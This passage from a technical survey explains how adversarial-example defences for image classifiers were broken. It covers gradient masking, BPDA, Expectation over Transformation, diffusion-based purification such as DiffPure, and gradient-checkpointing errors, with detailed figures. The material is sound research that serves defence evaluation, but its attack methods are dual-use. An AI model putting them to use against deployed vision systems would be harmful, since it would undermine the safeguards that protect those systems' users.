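| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 57.36 | 23.92 | 50.77 | 26.64 |

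PGD barely affected Hyperprior. Even after 400 steps, accuracy was 79.18% on a sample of 5,000 images. When Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient through the compressor with random noise and ran the attack again, accuracy was 78.74%, so the real gradient had been no more useful to the attacker than noise. BPDA with the U-Net reduced accuracy from 78.73% to 0.98%, even at half the budget. An evaluator who ran only PGD would have ranked Hyperprior as by far the most robust compressor in the table, when it is actually the weakest.

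Repeatedly compressing an image can also mask the gradient. The same group had earlier reported that repetition made the defence stronger. In the new tests, 50 rounds of JPEG kept 67.92% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% when the attacker used the gradient of a single round. One round of JPEG kept 5.50%, so the other 49 added very little robustness.

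### Whether realism is a real defence

The high-realism compressors resisted attack better. Under the strongest attack on each compressor at 4/255, HiFiC kept 11.83% accuracy, compared with 0.98% for Hyperprior, and CRDR kept 34.50% at high realism, compared with 16.30% at low realism. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes these defences harder to attack and that gradient masking does not explain the difference. They argue that realistic reconstructions stay close to the photographs the classifier trained on, and that the invented detail obscures the adversarial noise.

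They have two main arguments against masking. First, the true gradient gave the strongest or nearly the strongest attack on high-realism CRDR in most tests. If masking were present, a substitute gradient should have worked clearly better. Second, they measured how much the loss varies around attacked images, since a jagged loss surface can mislead gradient attacks. The standard deviation was 0.33 at low realism and 0.32 at high realism, so realism had not made the surface rougher.

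These arguments support the comparison between high and low realism better than they support the robustness figures. The standard deviation was only 0.05 for the classifier without a compressor, so its surface is much smoother than that of either version of CRDR. At 16/255, ten-step PGD reduced high-realism CRDR to 13.93%, and the U-Net attack reduced it to 7.98%. Räber and colleagues accept that CRDR still masks its gradients to some extent.

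The number of attack steps mattered more. Most of their PGD attacks took ten steps. In a test on 5,000 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, high-realism CRDR kept 24.36% accuracy after ten steps, 8.86% after 100 and 6.46% after 400, and its accuracy was still falling. The low-realism version ended at 1.52%. Its lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of the gap, since it kept about a thirtieth of its clean accuracy while the high-realism version kept about a tenth. Realism seems to help, but it leaves little robustness at this budget.

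Adversarial training does considerably better. Räber and colleagues tested 11 of RobustBench's leading ImageNet models, which kept 39% to 51% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Putting high-realism CRDR in front of the models lowered the accuracy of all 11 by 5 to 8 points. The researchers suggest that compression may remove details these models rely on, or that the models may have adapted too closely to the exact kind of noise PGD produces, but they did not test which explanation is right.

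Räber and colleagues also left out compressors based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic pictures, because attacking them takes too much computing power. They did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds, so it is unclear whether the smaller differences between compressors are meaningful. They call for attacks designed for high-realism compressors, including new loss functions and attacks on the features that compression preserves.

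## Randomised defences: gradients that change with every query

Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined relied mainly on stochastic gradients, which differ on every query because the defence makes random choices. One was stochastic activation pruning, and the other was random resizing and padding. Researchers still disagree about whether randomness makes a model harder to fool or only increases the computation needed to attack it.

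### Averaging over the randomness

Suppose a defence changes a picture x with a function t, which it draws at random from a fixed set, such as all the ways of shifting the picture by a few pixels. The attacker can compute the gradient for one draw, but the defence will use a different draw when it classifies the altered picture. The attacker therefore wants to raise the average loss over all draws, E[L(t(x))]. An average is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

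∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))]

Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which also defeated random cropping, estimates the expected gradient by averaging gradients over several random draws at each step. The expected gradient equals the gradient of the expected output only if the probability of each draw does not depend on the image.

If the gradient for one colour value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the correct sign is positive, but a single draw is positive only about 54% of the time. Averaging n draws divides the standard deviation by √n, so an average of 10 draws has the correct sign about 62% of the time and an average of 100 about 84%. If every colour value behaved like this, FGSM with a single draw would move about 46% of them the wrong way, which would cancel most of the attack's effect.

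### Stochastic activation pruning

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The best strategy in such a game is generally random, because a predictable player is easy to beat, like a goalkeeper who always dives left.

Their defence makes r random draws from the neurons in each layer, favouring those with larger outputs, and sets the outputs of the rest to zero. A neuron with probability p on each draw is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. The defence divides the output of each kept neuron by this probability, so the neuron's average output is unchanged. With p = 0.01 and r = 100, a neuron is kept 63% of the time, and its output is then multiplied by about 1.58. The method can be applied to a network that is already trained.

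Most of Dhillon and colleagues' tests used FGSM, with gradients averaged over 100 draws. They also ran an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 with 10 draws per step. It changed each colour value by one level per step, so with a limit of four levels it took only four steps. The pruned network kept 76.7% accuracy under this attack. When they ran the attack on the unpruned network and tested the resulting images on the pruned one, its accuracy fell to 50.8%. They explained that attacks on the pruned network were noisier and needed more computation. The gap also meant that the direct attack was missing adversarial examples.

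Athalye and colleagues ran a longer attack, also with 10 draws per step. They first had to stop the gradients from exploding, which happened because the backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero. Accuracy then fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. The probabilities in this defence depend on the picture, so the averaged gradient is not exact, but it was accurate enough for the attack to work.

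### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) randomise the picture before it reaches the network. Their defence resizes a 299 × 299 picture to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame padded with zeros. They counted 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second of 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

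Their strongest attacker knew about the defence and tried to fool the network on 21 fixed patterns at once. They called an attack on all the patterns "computationally impossible" and wrote that it might not even converge. The lowest accuracy they measured for Inception v3 was 32.8%, under FGSM with a budget of 10/255. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack left accuracy at 62.9%, although it left only 0.6% on the 21 patterns it had used. The attack had fitted those patterns so closely that it often failed on others.

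An attacker can estimate the average loss from a sample of patterns instead of considering all of them at once. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, a smaller budget than the one used for the 32.8% result, and the network returned the attacker's chosen class every time.

### Counting success with one try or many

A randomised model can classify the same picture correctly on one query and wrongly on the next, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as a successful attack. The table shows how much this choice matters if each query is independent.

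| Chance of a mistake on one query | Wrong 10 times out of 10 | Wrong at least once in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 100% |

Athalye and colleagues repeated their measurements with the 10-out-of-10 rule, which counts a picture as correctly classified if the model gets it right even once, so one lucky draw is not enough for an attack to succeed. Random resizing and padding still had 0.0% accuracy, and stochastic activation pruning had less than 10% at ε = 0.031.

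*Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes averaging the model's logits over many draws and scoring only the resulting label. It argues that the usual 10 to 30 draws may be too few to declare an attack successful. This rule suits a defence that also averages its predictions when deployed. If the deployed model instead answers from a single draw, the rule hides mistakes an attacker could exploit.

An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly may need the model to make only one mistake. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a model classifies a picture correctly with probability p, the probability that it does so N times in a row is pᴺ. For p = 0.95 and N = 100, that is 0.6%.

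They tested this on randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture. Resubmitting the same test pictures steadily lowered the accuracy of the version that drew new noise for each query, even with 100 copies per vote. Resubmitting them had no effect on a version that reused the same noise for every query.

### Small steps can replace averaging

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated some of the 2018 attacks with a single random draw per step. The table shows the number of gradients per picture and the share of attacks that succeeded.

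| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients with single draws | Success with single draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages over the randomness across its steps. If a colour value's gradient has the right sign 54% of the time, steps in the right direction tend to outnumber steps in the wrong one, and after 100 steps the value is on the right side of its starting point about three times in four. After 1,000 steps, it is on the right side more than 99% of the time, provided the steps are small enough to stay within the budget. This suggests that using only four steps weakened Dhillon and colleagues' test more than the noise in each gradient did.

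EOT becomes worthwhile when there is more randomness. On ImageNet networks with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, Gao and colleagues gave two targeted attacks 1,000 gradients each. The attack that averaged 10 draws at each of 100 steps succeeded 40.3% of the time, while the attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded 34.8% of the time. With less noise, averaging can be a poor choice. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) reports that, for a detector with noise of 0.1, EOT was weaker than ordinary PGD on the detector's underlying score. An evaluator should therefore try both EOT and ordinary PGD.

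### When the average gradient misleads

A randomised ensemble picks one of several networks for each query. The attacker can compute the average gradient exactly because there are only a few networks. But *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proves that an attack following this gradient can miss adversarial examples.

Suppose an ensemble uses each of two linear classifiers half the time. A picture crosses the first classifier's boundary if it moves 0.9 east and the second's if it moves 0.9 north, and the attacker can move it a distance of up to 1. Moving it east fools the first classifier, which makes the ensemble wrong half the time. But the average gradient, which EOT follows, points north-east, and a move of 1 in that direction takes the picture only 0.71 east and 0.71 north. This fools neither classifier, so the measured accuracy under attack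 is 100% when the true accuracy is 50%. EOT correctly raises the average loss, but a higher average loss does not always mean more mistakes.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble uses most often. For each network, it estimates the nearest decision boundary, adjusts the perturbation to cross it, and keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise.

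Dbouk and Shanbhag tested ARC on ensembles built with a method by Rafael Pinot and colleagues, which trains a second network on adversarial examples from the first. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, one such pair had 61.1% accuracy under PGD with the average gradient and 40.7% under ARC. The first network alone had 45.7% under PGD. With ten random restarts, the pair's measured accuracy under PGD rose slightly, to 62.95%, so the restarts did not expose the problem. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied how often the ensemble used each network, and found it was most robust to ARC when it always used the first.

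### Real robustness or only cost

Pinot and colleagues argued from game theory that a randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. The example with two classifiers partly supports them. An attacker with one try could always fool either classifier alone, but fools the random pair only half the time. With ten tries, the chance of fooling the pair at least once is 99.9%. A deterministic model that averaged the two classifiers' outputs would do better, because its boundary is 1.27 away, too far for the attacker to reach. The random pair's advantage over that model is that it runs one network per query instead of two.

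Lucas and colleagues also found that combining predictions mattered more for robustness than randomness did. With at least five noisy copies per vote, randomised smoothing was about as robust to PGD when it reused the same noise as when it drew fresh noise. The result was less clear for DiffPure, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with one. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning. The 21-point difference between fresh noise and a single pattern could mean that randomness adds some real protection, or only that it made the attack less effective.

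Gao and colleagues argue that random transformations appear to add robustness because they cause errors on clean inputs. Their example has two classes of numbers, centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker who can shift a number by 1. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. The first two columns follow the calculation in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, and the third is their product.

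| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, classifier refitted | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Refitted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness with the second column, which leaves out inputs the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. By that measure, the noise helps until the defender restores clean accuracy. The last column shows that the noise never increased the number of inputs classified correctly under attack.

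They saw a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 networks with noise of standard deviation 0.25. Before the networks were retrained on noisy images, a targeted attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time, but clean accuracy was 14.7%, not much better than the 10% expected from random guessing. Retraining raised clean accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they have a principled reason for using it.

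Randomness does hinder a black-box attacker with limited queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies a model's logits by a random factor before returning its scores. The same pictures still fool the model, but an attacker guided by the scores has to average repeated queries. Averaging raised an attack's success rate to almost 80% against one earlier random defence and 70% against two others. The new method resisted averaging better, and a wider range of factors forced the attacker to use more queries.

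Averaging removes random noise but not a consistent distortion. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this to explain why its defence, which distorts the scores in a fixed way, withstood EOT better than random logit scaling did. It acknowledges that the experiment does not prove the explanation.

Recent white-box evaluations usually include EOT, but their other checks can be hard to interpret. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack with EOT, and 81.81% under Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in the standard AutoAttack suite. The paper treats the lower accuracy under AutoAttack as a sign that the gradients are informative, since masking often makes the gradient-free attack stronger. This evidence is weaker for a randomised model because randomness also disrupts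 black-box attacks, as Lucas and colleagues point out.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, try to make the averaging ineffective. They train a set of small image filters so that the gradients through different filters point in unrelated directions, and argue that this avoids masking because the gradients diverge instead of disappearing. Their theorem limits how often an attack computed on one filter transfers to the others, but it does not rule out a change that fools several filters at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag had warned that training an ensemble to have dissimilar gradients can inflate its measured robustness. In their tests, one ensemble of three networks that rarely shared adversarial examples had 43.36% accuracy under PGD with the average gradient but 14.88% under ARC.

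## Purification with generative models: gradients lost in long computations

A generative model learns what natural pictures look like and can produce new ones. Some defences use such a model to purify each input, moving it back towards natural pictures before an ordinary classifier labels it. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know which attack to expect. Purification usually takes many steps, each working on the output of the one before, so an attacker who wants the input gradient has to differentiate through all of them.

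### What a long chain does to a gradient

Suppose purification changes a single number x₀ in 100 steps. By the chain rule, the effect of the input on the output is a product of 100 derivatives:

dx₁₀₀/dx₀ = (dx₁₀₀/dx₉₉) · (dx₉₉/dx₉₈) · … · (dx₁/dx₀)

If every derivative is 0.9, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the gradient has almost vanished. If every derivative is 1.1, the product is about 13,800, and the gradient has exploded. After 1,000 steps at 0.9, the product is too small for a 32-bit number and rounds to zero.

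Until that happens, the gradient's size alone would not stop an ℓ∞ attack. But an image has thousands of values, and purification can shrink some patterns of change across them while stretching others. After 100 steps, a pattern that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each time is about 500 million times smaller than one that grows by 1.1. A 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, so when backpropagation adds the two contributions, the smaller one is lost to rounding. The remaining gradient describes only the most stretched patterns, and may poorly predict how the loss responds to other allowed changes.

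### PixelDefend

PixelDefend, one of the nine defences from the 2018 conference, uses PixelCNN, a model that predicts each colour value in a picture from the ones before it and can therefore estimate how probable the whole picture is. PixelDefend's designers argued that adversarial examples mostly have low probability under this model. The defence works through the picture one value at a time, looking for a more probable picture close to the input. On CIFAR-10, this can take 3,072 steps in sequence.

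PixelDefend's designers reported 46% accuracy at ε = 0.031 with an ordinarily trained classifier. They dismissed attacks on the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the purifier by using BPDA with the identity function, as they had for JPEG compression, and accuracy fell to 9%. When they put PixelDefend in front of a PGD-trained classifier, the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

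### Defense-GAN and reparameterisation

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture. To purify an input x, it searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖, using many steps of gradient descent from several random starts. It then classifies G(z) instead of x.

The designers attacked the defence by backpropagating through the whole search. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the most vulnerable version 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%, even with no limit on how much it could change the picture. An attack without such a limit should always succeed, so the low success rates were a sign that the gradients were unusable.

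Athalye and colleagues removed the search from the calculation with a change of variable, which they call reparameterisation. Let g be the purification step and f the classifier. The attacker writes the picture as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs purification leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The defended classifier's output f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), so the attacker can adjust z without differentiating through g.

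For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself. The attacker looks for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier makes a mistake and c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack searches only among pictures the generator can produce, and the gradient passes through the generator once. On MNIST, it found an adversarial example for every picture, and the average change was 1.46 times as large as the one needed to fool an undefended classifier.

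These examples would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, which would find the exact z behind each one and return the picture unchanged. They failed against the real version because its search is imperfect and usually finds a slightly different picture. The attack had kept its changes as small as possible, so its examples probably lay just across the classifier's decision boundary, where a slight shift can restore the right answer. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. Defense-GAN's remaining robustness came from errors in its search, so a more accurate search would have made it easier to attack.

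### How DiffPure works

Most recent purification defences use diffusion models, which people know mainly as image generators. A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of random noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds some noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noisy picture is

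x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t* rises from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 they used t* = 0.1. With the usual settings, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.16 on the 0–1 scale, roughly five times the common budget of 8/255. The model removes it in about 100 small steps. At each step, a network estimates which direction leads towards natural pictures, and the method moves the picture that way and adds a little fresh noise.

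The noise is meant to overwhelm the perturbation without destroying the picture's content. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures closer. They also derived an upper bound on the distance between the purified picture and the clean one. This bound grows with the noise level, so too much noise is harmful. Neither result limits how often the classifier can be wrong.

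To attack their own defence, they needed a gradient through all the denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal results at every step, which takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method. It starts from the purified picture and solves a second equation that retraces the denoising steps backwards while building up the gradient. This avoids storing the internal results, but the gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors in retracing the steps are small.

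With this gradient, averaged over 20 random draws, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 70.64% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, trained without extra data, had 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure kept 41% to 44% accuracy, depending on the classifier, and again beat adversarial training.

Nie and colleagues also tested a version that removes the noise without adding more along the way. Its accuracy was lower, at 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence, but the randomness may also have weakened their attack.

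### Approximate gradients

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process". A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, so the attacker computes gradients through a short version, often with five steps, and tests the resulting pictures on the full defence. The gradient is exact for the short version but only approximates the gradient of the full defence.

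The evaluation used 200 steps of PGD with 20 random draws per step on 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The accuracy of GDMP, which guides each denoising step towards the original input to preserve its content, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

The surrogate attack also showed that guidance weakened GDMP, an effect that BPDA had hidden. Under BPDA, GDMP's accuracy was about 75% with either of two kinds of guidance or with none. Under the surrogate attack, its accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with the standard kind and 6.88% with the other.

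The identity function worked well against PixelDefend, but it approximates a diffusion model poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that blurring filters and JPEG compression leave clean pictures nearly unchanged, while diffusion models make larger, structured changes to them.

Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Lee and Kim found the opposite when they attacked with surrogate gradients, as one such classifier had 69.03% accuracy alone but 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier. Learned compression had a similar effect on the adversarially trained ImageNet models.

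### How checkpoints make exact gradients affordable

An attacker can get the exact gradient by recomputing the internal results instead of storing them. The technique, gradient checkpointing, comes from the training of very deep networks. For DiffPure it works as follows:

1. Purify the picture as usual, saving only the picture after each step and a record of the random noise.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the purified picture.
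3. Load the picture from before the last step, rerun that step with the same noise, and backpropagate through it.
4. Discard the internal results and repeat with the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

Memory has to hold the network's internal results for only one step at a time. A hundred saved CIFAR-10 pictures take up about 1.2 megabytes, while in Lee and Kim's experiments ordinary backpropagation through 20 steps already filled a 40-gigabyte graphics card. The method requires one extra run of the denoising steps.

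*DiffAttack* (2023), an early attack that handled the chain in segments, lists vanishing and exploding gradients among the obstacles, along with memory and randomness. It adds an extra loss at intermediate denoising steps to guide the attack. Later attacks used exact gradients without the extra loss and did about as well or better, so DiffPure's protection probably did not come from vanishing gradients.

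### Faulty gradient code

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the rerun steps match the original ones. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined the earlier attacks and found errors in every checkpointing implementation.

One fault came from rounding. A widely used software library tracks the noise level in one number format, and checkpointing code that uses another reruns each step at a very slightly different noise level. On one CIFAR-10 picture, the resulting errors built up over DiffPure's 100 steps until they were as large as the gradient. Kassis and colleagues suspect that several earlier attacks had this fault.

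In guided defences such as GDMP, the input affects the result both as the starting picture and as the target that guides every step. Earlier code computed the gradient through only the first of these routes. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not track by default. In a test on GDMP, leaving out the guidance route produced an error many times larger than the correct gradient.

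This matters most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. If the gradient calculation omits the path through the guidance, the attacker has no useful gradient. The defence's reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. With the missing path restored, accuracy was 25.78% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a success for the attacker.

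To measure the effect of the corrected code on DiffPure's results, Kassis and colleagues repeated an evaluation from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which had also used checkpointing. The test purifies each finished adversarial example 20 times and counts any mistake as a success for the attack. Robust accuracy was 56.25% in the original evaluation and 30.86% with the corrected code. The two evaluations used different test images, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

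The exact gradient did not always beat a good approximation. When Kassis and colleagues judged each picture on a single purification, as most earlier work had done, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy under attack, close to the 48.28% that Lee and Kim had reported with their surrogate gradient. With a majority vote over ten purified copies, the exact gradient made the attack stronger, leaving 39.45% accuracy compared with 43.75% for the surrogate. The difference is 11 pictures out of 256, which is weaker evidence than Kassis and colleagues suggest when they describe it as unequivocal proof.

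### Too few random draws

DiffPure gives a different result each time it purifies a picture, and using too few draws can distort an evaluation. Attackers usually average 10 to 20 draws to estimate the gradient, but Kassis and colleagues found that these estimates still varied a good deal and stabilised only at about 64 draws. Using too few draws may also explain a disagreement about AutoAttack. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, much more than the 46.84% it kept under PGD. Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with 128 draws and got 48.05% in only ten attack steps. They point out that the standard software purifies the draws one at a time, which had made using many draws impractical.

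Purification is random, so the final count should not rest on a single purification if the attacker can submit the same picture again. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten purified copies fooled the classifier. Under this rule, Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 17.19% for DiffPure with the standard attack, and 10.16% with a corrected version of Wang and colleagues' attack, which concentrates on the random draws that are easiest to fool.

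Both figures come from a harsher test than they appear to. Both teams check ten copies at every step of the attack, and Kassis and colleagues' attack ran for up to 100 steps, stopping at the first success. The attacker may therefore get as many as 1,000 chances, which is realistic against a spam filter that anyone can query but not against a login system that blocks users after ten attempts.

Counting a success as soon as it appears can also make an attack look stronger than it is, because the misclassification may have been due to chance. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid this by saving the finished adversarial examples and purifying them again with fresh noise. When they tested the DiffAttack method this way, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57% with predictions averaged over 50 purifications, compared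 with the 46.88% that *DiffAttack* had reported.

Their own attack, with exact gradients averaged over 20 draws, left 45.69% accuracy with one purification and 42.75% with 50. Averaging over purifications helped the defence against DiffAttack but hurt it slightly here, because averaging nearly always gives the right answer when an adversarial example fools the classifier on 30% of draws, and the wrong answer when it does so on 70%.

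### The defenders' replies

Researchers who build these defences have largely accepted that the early figures were too high. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports that DiffPure and GDMP are less robust than their designers claimed, but argues that their randomness still gives them real protection. *ADBM* (2024) criticises the adjoint and surrogate attacks for not computing the full gradient, and proposes a new purifier in response.

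Lee and Kim proposed a stronger defence that purifies the image eight times, adding little noise at first and more later. Its accuracy under their attack was 55.82% on CIFAR-10, nine points higher than DiffPure's. On ImageNet at 4/255, its accuracy was 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network they tested. They attacked it with surrogate gradients, which later work found weaker in some tests.

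Kassis and colleagues recommend the majority vote as a better way to use DiffPure. They also argue that no version can rely on the diffusion model to return natural pictures. The denoiser is a neural network whose errors an attacker can exploit, and an attack that follows the correct gradient finds changes that make the purifier itself produce a picture of the wrong class. Their theorem explains how the attack works, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy will remain.

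Some new defences are still evaluated with the old tests. *NADD* (2026) acknowledges that adjoint gradients are not exact but uses them where it cannot compute full gradients. Its robustness figures for those cases may be too high for the same reason DiffPure's were.

### How much robustness remains

The table lists the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Rows marked with an asterisk use a larger classifier.

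| Evaluation | Gradient | How the evaluators judged each picture | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | 46.84 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 48.05 |
| Kassis and colleagues* | Exact | Any mistake in 10 copies, at every attack step | 17.19 |
| Kassis and colleagues* | Exact | Majority of 10 copies | 39.45 |
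| Kassis and colleagues* | Exact | Majority of 128 copies | 47.72 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 fresh copies | 42.75 |

The best-supported estimate in 2026 is that DiffPure keeps a little over 40% accuracy under attack when the defender combines many purified copies of each picture. Du and colleagues' figure of 42.75% comes from the strongest method, which combines exact gradients with fresh random draws, and Kassis and colleagues' two majority-vote figures lie on either side of it. With 256 test pictures, chance can move a figure by about six points either way. A variant with a different type of diffusion model kept 35.29% in Du and colleagues' tests. If the defender purifies each picture only once and the attacker can keep trying, accuracy is nearer 10% to 20%.

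An undefended classifier would keep almost no accuracy at this budget, so purification does provide some robustness. Adversarial training provides more. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained network of the same design kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. DiffPure is more accurate on clean pictures, at about 93% with averaging compared with 87.5% for that network, but it is slow. Purifying 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 picture took 26.5 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, and ten copies took 6.5 seconds.

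Purification does much worse against changes that are not limited by a norm. Kassis and colleagues built an attack that alters neighbouring pixels together, making smooth changes that the added noise does not hide. They limited these changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of ε. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure kept 0.78%, so this weakness is not specific to purification.

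The estimate for ordinary budgets may fall further, because an attack with exact gradients can still be too short. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages, using exact gradients through every denoising step. Extending the attack to 180 steps lowered one purifier's accuracy by 15 points and another's by 2.5, on a sample of only 20 pages. At a budget of 128/255, enough to turn any page plain grey, the two purifiers' accuracy was still 30% and 35%. Lucky guesses may explain part of this accuracy, but the attack probably still missed adversarial examples.

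## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: a defence and an attack that both needed correcting

Faulty gradient code made several purification defences look more robust than they were, but a coding error can also make a defence look too weak. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Three months later, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) reported an attack that reduced both to nearly zero. The attack code had allowed perturbations larger than the limit, and the corrected accuracies are 10.9% and 13.6%.

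### Many resolutions and many layers

The defence turns each 32 × 32 picture into four versions, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and scales them back up to full size. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 0–1 scale, about six times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The network receives all four together, as 12 colour channels instead of three. The design imitates the human eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and sees less detail away from the centre of its view.

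The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer of ResNet-152, a deep network. When an attack changed the final layer's prediction from dog to car, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predicted dog. The defence therefore combines the predictions of many layers in what they call a self-ensemble.

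These measurements used attacks aimed at one layer at a time. They show that a perturbation that fools one layer often doesn't fool the others, but not whether a perturbation aimed at all the layers could fool many of them at once.

### CrossMax on a small table

The usual way to combine predictions is to average the logits, but then an attacker can concentrate on one layer and make its logit for the wrong class so large that it decides the average. CrossMax, the defence's own rule, is meant to prevent this. Its inspiration is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid cannot set the price. The rule has three steps:

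1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest score across the layers. The class with the highest result wins.

The public code uses k = 3. The example below uses k = 2, with three layers and two classes, and the picture shows a dog.

| Layer | Dog, raw | Car, raw | Dog, step 1 | Car, step 1 | Dog, step 2 | Car, step 2 |
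|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 7 | 3 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −3 |
| Late | 10 | 2 | 0 | −8 | 0 | −7 |
| Second highest | | | | | 0 | −3 |

Dog wins 0 to −3. An attacker who wants "car" can try to lower dog's score or raise car's. Dog's score stays at exactly 0 as long as any two layers rank dog first, so its gradient is zero.

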